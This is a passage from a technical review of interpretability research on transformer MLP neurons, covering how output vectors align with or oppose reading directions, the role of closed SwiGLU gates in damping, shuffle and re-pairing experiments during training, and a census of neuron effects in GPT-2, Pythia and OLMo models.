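The altered model still worked, but after 118 million tokens without any closed-gate output, its loss was 0.165 nats higher than the control's. Llama-3.2-1B also lost its cancellation, and its loss was 0.341 nats higher. Closed gates are therefore necessary for the damping in these models as trained. The remaining increase in loss doesn't establish whether damping itself is useful, because closed gates may carry other information, such as the grammatical distinctions that Kong et al. found.

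All of these interventions set closed-gate output to zero, which removes both its average and its variation between tokens. Replacing each neuron's closed-gate output with its average would remove only the variation, so it would better test whether the model uses that variation. In the entropy-neuron experiments by Tighidet and colleagues, an ablation changed almost none of the answers or nearly all of them, depending on the replacement value.

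### Reversing the output vectors

Oh and colleagues multiplied the output vectors of opposed neurons by −1 in the ungated GELU models they trained. This reversed the sign of the alignment, so that these neurons wrote along the direction they read. The models' predictions shifted towards common tokens.

Reversing w_out changes neither its length nor the neuron's response to a given input, so a change in the neuron's strength can't explain the effect. However, the intervention is larger than an ablation, because a neuron that added a · w_out now adds −a · w_out, a difference of twice its original output. It also reverses the part of the output unrelated to the neuron's reading direction, which can be the larger part.

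A narrower version would reverse only the part of w_out along the reading direction. If r is that direction with length 1, the new output vector is

w_out − 2 (w_out · r) r.

This vector has the same length as w_out, but its cosine with r has the opposite sign. The rest of the neuron's output is unchanged. If the shift towards common tokens persisted after this change, the alignment would be a much more likely cause.

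Such an effect could plausibly arise because small changes compound across layers. Suppose a nearly linear neuron has vectors of length 1 and a cosine of −0.4. It multiplies the component of the stream that it reads by 0.6, and its reversed version multiplies it by 1.4. If neurons in five successive layers acted on the same component, the original neurons would shrink it to 8% of its original size, while the reversed ones would increase it to more than five times its original size. A few directions could then dominate the stream, and normalization would shrink everything else, including information about the context.

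But the shift could also be a general effect of damaging the model. A model that can no longer use the context can still predict from overall token frequencies, which favors common tokens. Distinguishing the two explanations would require reversing amplifying neurons with equally large outputs and checking whether the predictions shift the same way.

Amplifying neurons suitable as controls are hard to find. In the largest model, which has 405 million parameters and 24 layers, 83% of neurons are opposed. Oh and colleagues call the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer its core, and 98.5% of core neurons are opposed. The few amplifying ones are in the last two layers. In the other 22 layers, an amplifying control would have to come from the more weakly coupled neurons outside the core, so matching for depth makes it harder to match for coupling strength.

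The definition of the core also mixes alignment with size. It ranks neurons by the absolute value of

‖r̄‖ ‖w_out‖ cos(r̄, w_out),

where r̄ is the neuron's average effective reading direction. A neuron with vector lengths of 3 and 2 and a cosine of −0.2 scores 1.2. One with two vectors of length 1 and a cosine of −0.8 scores only 0.8, even though it is much more strongly opposed. For comparison with the core, Oh and colleagues use amplifying neurons, neurons with output vectors of similar length, and random neurons outside the core. The length-matched group is important here, though it doesn't equalize the lengths of the effective reading directions, which also depend on how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs.

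Oh and colleagues added removal checks because later layers can suppress tokens that a neuron's output vector promotes. Removing a neuron measures its effect after those layers have responded. Removal also helps to interpret the reversal. If the model responded linearly, removing the opposed neurons would shift the predictions in the same direction as reversing them, but half as far. A shift that appeared only after reversal would suggest that the new sign caused it, rather than the loss of the original output.

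Most single neurons have little visible effect on the predictions. Oh and colleagues examined every neuron in three training runs of the largest model, using tokens that activate it. Only about one neuron in twelve changed the token scores by more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest scores, their threshold for a substantial effect, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the network. About seven in ten wrote against the direction they read and mainly affected the inputs of neurons in later layers. Reversing many opposed neurons therefore probably shifts predictions through a long chain of changes, most of which a list of each neuron's top tokens would miss.

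The same intervention would be especially useful in a gated model. Reversing w_out turns a conditional enrichment neuron into a conditional depletion neuron without changing its gate, its vector lengths or its layer. Proportional change and orthogonal output neurons stay in their classes when their outputs are reversed, so they could serve as a control. If reversing them did as much damage as reversing an equally strong set of conditional enrichment neurons, the damage would come from reversed outputs in general. If it did much less, the relation between input and output vectors would be the more likely cause.

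## What training experiments show about paired vectors

Oh and colleagues trained models from scratch and compared neurons' reading and output vectors throughout training. They wanted to learn how output vectors come to point along or against reading vectors, which the cosines of a finished model can't show. They also tested whether a neuron's output vector matches its own reading vectors better than other output vectors from the same layer do.

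Most of the models they trained use GELU and have no gates:

| Parameters | Activation | Layers | Stream dimensions | Training tokens | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.9 million | GELU | 4 | 256 | 0.33 billion | 9 |
| 123.6 million | GELU | 12 | 768 | 2.47 billion | 3 per setting |
| 405.3 million | GELU | 24 | 1,024 | 8.11 billion | 3 |
| 123.5 million | SwiGLU | 12 | 768 | 2.47 billion | 3 |

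The new models were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The study also measured released models, including OLMo-1B (which is gated), seven sizes of Pythia, and the five replications of GPT-2 small that Gurnee and colleagues had searched for universal neurons. The new models had little training by comparison. The largest was trained on 8 billion tokens, while the final OLMo-1B checkpoint had been trained on about 3.1 trillion.

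### The re-pairing test

A layer's Jacobian, J, is the matrix that turns a small change in the residual stream into the resulting change in the layer's output. It is a sum over neurons,

J = Σ w_out rᵀ,

where r is the neuron's effective reading direction at a given input, meaning the gradient of its activation. A layer reads from the same stream it writes to, so J is square and has the same shape as its transpose Jᵀ, in which each neuron's reading direction and output vector trade places. Oh and colleagues measured how similar the two matrices are:

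C = ⟨J, Jᵀ⟩ / ‖J‖².

The angle brackets mean multiplying the matrices entry by entry and summing the results. C is 1 when J is symmetric and −1 when J is the negative of its transpose. For a layer with a single neuron, C is the squared cosine between r and w_out.

If three neurons read along perpendicular directions and each writes the negative of what it reads, J is the negative of the identity matrix and C is 1. If their output vectors are then reassigned in a cycle, so that the first neuron writes against the second's reading direction, the second against the third's, and the third against the first's, C drops to 0 even though the layer contains the same vectors. If only the first two neurons swap their original output vectors, C stays at 1 because each writes against the direction the other reads. A high C can therefore come from neurons that write along their own reading directions or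 from neurons that read each other's outputs. C also ignores sign, so three neurons that each amplify what they read would also get 1.

As a test, Oh and colleagues shuffled the output vectors among the neurons of a trained layer 999 times. If the trained pairing were arbitrary, it would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than every shuffle.

The score was outside the range of the shuffles in every trained model, but within it at initialization. Combining the reading vectors of one 405M run with the output vectors of another also gave a score close to the shuffles, so two sets of vectors don't match just because both are trained.

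One simpler explanation is that training gives the most active neurons the longest output vectors, without matching any directions. Shuffling output vectors only among neurons with similar activity and output length tests this explanation. In the 124M models, 99% of the gap between the trained score and the average shuffled score remained, both with and without gates. The gap in the SwiGLU models was about a third of that in the matching GELU models, but the trained score was still beyond every shuffled score.

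In the middle layers of the 405M models, only a third of the symmetry came from neurons that write along their own reading directions. The rest came from pairs of neurons that read each other's outputs. The three cosines don't measure this part because they compare vectors only within a single neuron.

The effect on predictions is harder to demonstrate. Oh and colleagues looked for pairs of shuffles that changed the layer's weights, Jacobian and output by about the same amount but lowered the symmetry by different amounts. In all six runs of the smallest model, the shuffle that lowered the symmetry more raised the loss more, but only by 0.004 to 0.009 nats. A simple autoencoder trained on images of handwritten digits passed the same test, so the pairing is not specific to language.

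### From pairing to sign

Oh and colleagues used two dot products to recover the sign. The weight-level coordinate is w_in · w_out, which has the same sign as the input-output cosine. The effective coordinate is r̄ · w_out, where r̄ is the average of r over real inputs. They used the effective coordinate to classify neurons as opposed or amplifying.

The share of opposed neurons in the 405M models is 83%, compared with half at initialization. The 83% figure comes from averaging r over only eight token positions, which is enough for strongly paired neurons but makes the sign of r almost random for weakly paired ones. Elsewhere in the paper, the share for the same models is about 95%, probably because that count uses a sample of 4,096 positions.

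The opposition also appears across the whole layer. In layers 5 to 21, more than 90% of the symmetric part of the Jacobian, measured by squared size, opposes changes in the residual stream. After shuffling, the share is about half.

The two coordinates agree in sign for 99% of neurons in the small GELU models and 96% in the 405M ones. But this agreement does not hold across all ungated models. It fell from 96% to 78% when Oh and colleagues deepened the smallest model from four layers to twelve. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the share of neurons classified as opposed differs by 35 percentage points between the two coordinates. GELU has a negative slope below about −0.75, so if a neuron's pre-activation is usually in that range, its output usually falls as its pre-activation rises.

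GPT-2 small is ungated, but it doesn't completely reverse the order that Gerstner and Schütze found in gated models, because its share of neurons with a negative weight-level coordinate rises with depth. The web-text models with four to twelve layers come closer to a reversal. Almost all of their early neurons are opposed when classified by their weights, and the amplifying share grows to between a quarter and a half in the back half of the layers. The order across layers therefore differs even among ungated models, so the absence of a gate can't be the only reason for it.

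### When the sign forms

In the smallest models, the trained pairing was distinguishable from shuffled pairings by step 100 of 20,000. In the 405M models, 56% of neurons were opposed at step 100 and 97% at step 1,000, about 6% of the way through training.

In the released models, the sign also settled long before the pairing became strong. The table follows the core, each layer's 16 most strongly paired neurons. Each figure is a median over the layers between the first and the last:

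| Model | Step at which most of the core stays opposed | Core strength at that step, relative to the end | Step at which the layer reaches half its final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, five runs | 200 | 1% | 20,000 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,000 | 3% | 14,000 |
| Pythia-1B | 1,000 | 2% | 20,000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 2% | 23,000 |

Strength here means the size of the effective coordinate, and the last column sums this over all neurons. Between early and late training, a neuron's vectors can grow and turn considerably while the angle keeps its sign.

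The five GPT-2 runs started from different random weights, but the core of any given layer turned opposed at steps within a factor of two of each other. The first layer's timing was an exception, as its core amplified for more than 100 billion tokens before it turned. The other layers turned roughly in order from the output end of the network to the input end. In most of the models that Oh and colleagues trained, the order ran the other way, starting with the first layer. They tried adding GPT-2's attention scaling and learned position embeddings, but neither reversed the order.

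The push that turns output vectors against their reading directions seems to be slight and brief. At step 100, the loss gradient was moving 55% to 56% of the output vectors in the 405M models that way. By step 1,000 the split was about even, and it was still about even at the end of training. A small bias acting on a vector can add up over hundreds of steps, but this doesn't explain why the loss favors opposition, a question Oh and colleagues leave open.

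Early in training, the predictions hardly depend on the sign. Oh and colleagues removed the part of each output vector that lies along the neuron's average reading direction. At step 200, when most cores of the 405M models were already opposed, doing this in all layers raised the loss by only 0.004 nats. At the end of training, it raised the loss by 21 to 22 nats, far more than removing a random part of the same size did.

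Most of that late increase in loss comes from a component shared by the reading directions in a layer, rather than from the neurons' individual pairings. Removing only the part of the output associated with this shared component raised the loss by about 6 nats, summed over separate tests of each layer, while removing the neuron-specific remainder raised it by less than 0.4 nats. About 60% of the damping along the shared component survives shuffling, so that portion doesn't depend on which output vector belongs to which neuron.

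A neuron's sign usually holds for most of training, but the tokens it promotes keep changing. Most neurons in the first cores are still opposed at the end of training, but the tokens they promote then have nothing in common with the ones they promoted when the core formed. Even late in training, more than half of a neuron's promoted tokens change from one saved checkpoint to the next, so a token list describes a neuron only at one checkpoint. Some signs also change: 36 of the 256 neurons in OLMo-1B's final cores changed sign at least once between the ten checkpoints examined.

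### Output vectors that grow back

Shuffling a finished model shows that its pairing is unusual. To see whether training would rebuild the pairing, Oh and colleagues interrupted the training of the smallest models at one of four points, shuffled the output vectors within each layer, and resumed training on the same batches of text as an uninterrupted control run. They moved each vector to its new neuron along with its optimizer state, which summarizes its earlier gradients.

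The reading directions barely moved. Each output vector turned towards the output vector that its new reading direction had been paired with in the control run. At the end, the cosine between the two was between 0.2 and 0.6, whereas random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.06. Shuffling the reading vectors instead gave the same result, with the output vectors again turning to fit their new reading vectors.

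The way gradients work makes this plausible. The gradient for a neuron's output vector is

Σ f(x) δ(x),

summed over tokens, where f(x) is the neuron's activation and δ(x) is the gradient of the loss at the point where the layer writes to the stream. Only tokens on which the neuron is active contribute much. The reading vectors determine which tokens those are, so the output vector learns whatever is useful in those contexts.

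After the three earlier interruptions, the final loss was within 0.004 nats of the control, although the output vectors had returned only partway to their old pairing. Most of the increase in loss disappeared before the vectors were even halfway to their final alignment. After the latest interruption, too little training remained to close the gap. The relation between a neuron's vectors is therefore a product of training, but a different set of pairs can support equally good predictions. This is a reason for caution about treating any particular neuron's role as essential.

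### Text without word order

The opposed core formed on all four kinds of natural text that Oh and colleagues tried: web pages, children's stories, news and books. They trained models with 4, 6, 8 and 12 layers on each. Amplifying core neurons were rare and appeared in the last layers, apart from a few weak ones in the first layer of the 12-layer models.

Putting the tokens of the web text in random order keeps the frequency of every token but makes it impossible to predict the next one from its context. Models trained on this shuffled text learned only the token frequencies, and their cores ended with effective coordinates near zero. The same happened with random tokens drawn from an artificial frequency distribution.

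The re-pairing test still succeeded on shuffled text, with and without gates, so training matches output vectors to reading directions even when there is no context to learn from. Strong opposition, however, develops only when the text has some order.

Very local token order is enough for the core to form. Oh and colleagues cut the text into short chunks and shuffled the chunks, keeping the order of the tokens inside each one. With chunks of two tokens, the core reached a tenth of its usual strength. It reached more than half with chunks of four, four fifths with chunks of eight, and full strength with chunks of 32. With two-token chunks, more than a fifth of the core neurons were amplifying, including the whole core of the first layer.

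These experiments can't isolate which property of ordered text matters. Destroying the order also removes almost everything a model could learn beyond frequencies, so the layers have little to compute, and training may not produce strong pairings of either sign in their neurons.

### What most neurons affect

To see what the pairings do, Oh and colleagues sorted all 294,912 neurons in the three 405M runs, mainly by whether their output affects later layers or the token scores. As before, an effect on the scores is large if it exceeds a quarter of the gap between the two highest scores.

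| Group | Share of neurons | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stream neurons | 71–72% | later layers respond, but the direct effect on token scores is small |
| Logit neurons | 8% | large direct effect on token scores |
| Nudges | 10% | direct effect on token scores below the cutoff |
| Subject-specific neurons | 7–8% | respond to or promote numbers, dates, citations or non-Latin text, with effects of any size |
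| Unclear or unreadable | 3% | – |

The effect sizes come from computer measurements, but language models wrote the descriptions and assigned neurons to groups. A second language model, given a sample of the same records, chose the same group for about 92% of neurons but the same finer class within the group for only 76%. The share of neurons in each group is therefore more reliable than the share in each class.

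The share of neurons with a large effect is 10.6% when the cutoff is a quarter of the gap, but 16.8% at a fifth and 7.0% at three tenths. The 10.6% includes some subject-specific neurons. These shares are for strong activations. Only 1% of the neurons with large effects still had a large effect at their median activation, so even a neuron in the logit group substantially changes the next token's score on only a small share of the tokens that activate it.

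The response to a neuron's output is much more diffuse in later layers. In the next layer, about 1,800 of the 4,096 neurons carry most of the response. Four layers on, the effect is about 60% of what would be expected if the output stayed unchanged in the residual stream, and twelve layers on, it is about 20%. The layers in between gradually reduce the output, usually without reversing it.

The census helps explain why only 0.78% of neurons in OLMo-7B fit one of the output-based roles under Gerstner and Schütze's strict cutoffs. If gated models are similar in this respect, looser cutoffs would find more prediction and suppression neurons, but most neurons would still have no role that is visible in the unembedding.

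An opposed neuron also isn't usually a token suppressor. Oh and colleagues compared the 16 tokens most similar to each neuron's average reading direction with the 16 that its output vector suppresses most. The two lists shared no tokens for about three quarters of neurons. A neuron can write against a direction without suppressing the tokens most similar to that direction, because most of its output vector usually points elsewhere.

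### Where the weights of gated models mislead

The two coordinates differ most in gated models. In the first layer of OLMo-1B, only about one neuron in 200 is opposed on the weight-level coordinate, meaning its output vector points against its input vector, but all but about one in 200 are opposed on the effective coordinate. The layer's 16 core neurons oppose their reading directions most strongly, yet their weights are among those that look most like enrichment, with weight-level coordinates of 0.16 to 0.23 compared with a median of 0.06 for the layer.

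The gate accounts for this. Leaving out the normalization's gain and some smaller terms, a gated neuron's average reading direction is

r̄ ≈ A w_in + B w_gate,

where A is the average gate value after Swish, and B is the average input pre-activation times the slope of Swish, both divided by the size of the stream. When closed gates make A negative, w_in enters the average with a minus sign. In OLMo-1B, multiplying the sign of A by the sign of w_in · w_out gives the correct effective sign for 92% to 97% of neurons, depending on the checkpoint.

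Oh and colleagues tested this explanation by leaving out the contributions from positions where the gate is closed. Agreement between the two coordinates rose to 90–92% in every gated model they measured. Leaving out random positions instead, matched either in number or in total contribution size, didn't change the signs. Almost all of the improvement came from the term with w_in, as expected if the reversed gate value is responsible.

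A comparison with other activation functions points the same way:

| Model | Neurons for which the two signs agree |
|---|---|
| Small GELU models, no gate | 99% |
| 405M GELU models, no gate | 96% |
| ReGLU, gated with ReLU | 97% |
| OLMo-1B, early layers, after 4 billion tokens | 80% |
| OLMo-1B, early layers, final checkpoint | 17% |

A ReGLU gate is never negative, so it can't flip the sign of the neuron's output, and the weights remain a good guide to the neuron's behavior. In OLMo-1B, the weights and the neurons' behavior stopped agreeing during training as the share of closed gates in the first quarter of the network rose from 18% to 84%. The small SwiGLU models that Oh and colleagues trained developed the same disagreement.

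Dam and Gopalakrishnan traced the same change in OLMo-1B by a different method. The damping of the previous layer's output grew from almost nothing at 2 billion tokens to about 30% of that output at 3 trillion. The layers' average damping came mainly from neurons with open gates and opposing weights early in training, and later from neurons with closed gates and aligned weights. The rise in the median input-output cosine shows that the weights moved towards enrichment, but the layers' average effect remained damping.

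It isn't clear whether the model needs this arrangement. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also trained 51-million-parameter models in which a closed gate outputs exactly zero. These models had only 32% of the usual damping, but over two runs their loss was indistinguishable from that of the normal models, so a small model can learn equally well without most of the damping. The evidence that closed gates matter to Kong et al.'s much larger models comes from clamping them after training, when the models already rely on them.

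### How far the two accounts agree

Gerstner and Schütze concluded from the positive median cosines that early-middle layers "enrich" the stream. This describes the weights correctly in all twelve of their models, and the training experiments don't contradict it. But it is wrong about what OLMo-1B's early layers do to the stream on an average token, and probably wrong about other gated models too.

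Oh and colleagues compare gated weights with effective signs layer by layer for only one released model, OLMo-1B. But Dam and Gopalakrishnan found damping on average in ten gated models, including Llama and Mistral, which suggests that the problem is broader. Most of those models have weights that point more strongly towards enrichment than OLMo-1B's, and most of their gates are also closed.

The effective coordinate also makes gated and ungated models look more alike. On an average input, most neurons in both OLMo-1B and GPT-2 small produce output that opposes their input. Ungated models do this mainly through output vectors that point against the input vectors, while the early layers of OLMo-1B do it mainly through closed gates. The weights do differ, and Gerstner and Schütze took the opposite signs in GPT-2 and in the gated models as evidence of quite different internal structures, but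 the neurons' behavior on an average input is more similar than those signs suggest.

The two accounts are compatible if "enrichment" refers to what a neuron does when its gate is open. The effective coordinate weights all tokens equally, including those on which the neuron writes very little. The conditional enrichment neuron in the earlier example, whose gate is open on 10% of tokens, counts as opposed because its average feedback on its own activation is −0.07. Weighting each token by the neuron's squared output changes the average to +1.4. Oh and colleagues note that such a weighted average can have the opposite sign from the unweighted one. Computing the weighted average for every neuron in OLMo-1B would show how many of the apparent conflicts come from tokens on which the neuron writes very little.

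The proposed link with factual recall has also not yet been ruled out, because it applies only when a model processes a subject's name. A neuron could enrich the residual stream there and dampen it slightly on thousands of unrelated tokens. Its average sign over ordinary text would then be negative, but this would not be evidence against its role in recall. A better test would measure the effective coordinate only at subjects' names, on prompts where the model retrieves the fact correctly.

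Weights are a more reliable guide near the end of the network. In the last two layers of OLMo-1B, the shares of opposed neurons on the two coordinates match, and most output vectors point against their input vectors. The strongest pairs can still behave differently from the majority. Of the 256 core neurons in OLMo-1B, 13 are amplifying, and they are in the last layer, where the census of weights suggested depletion.
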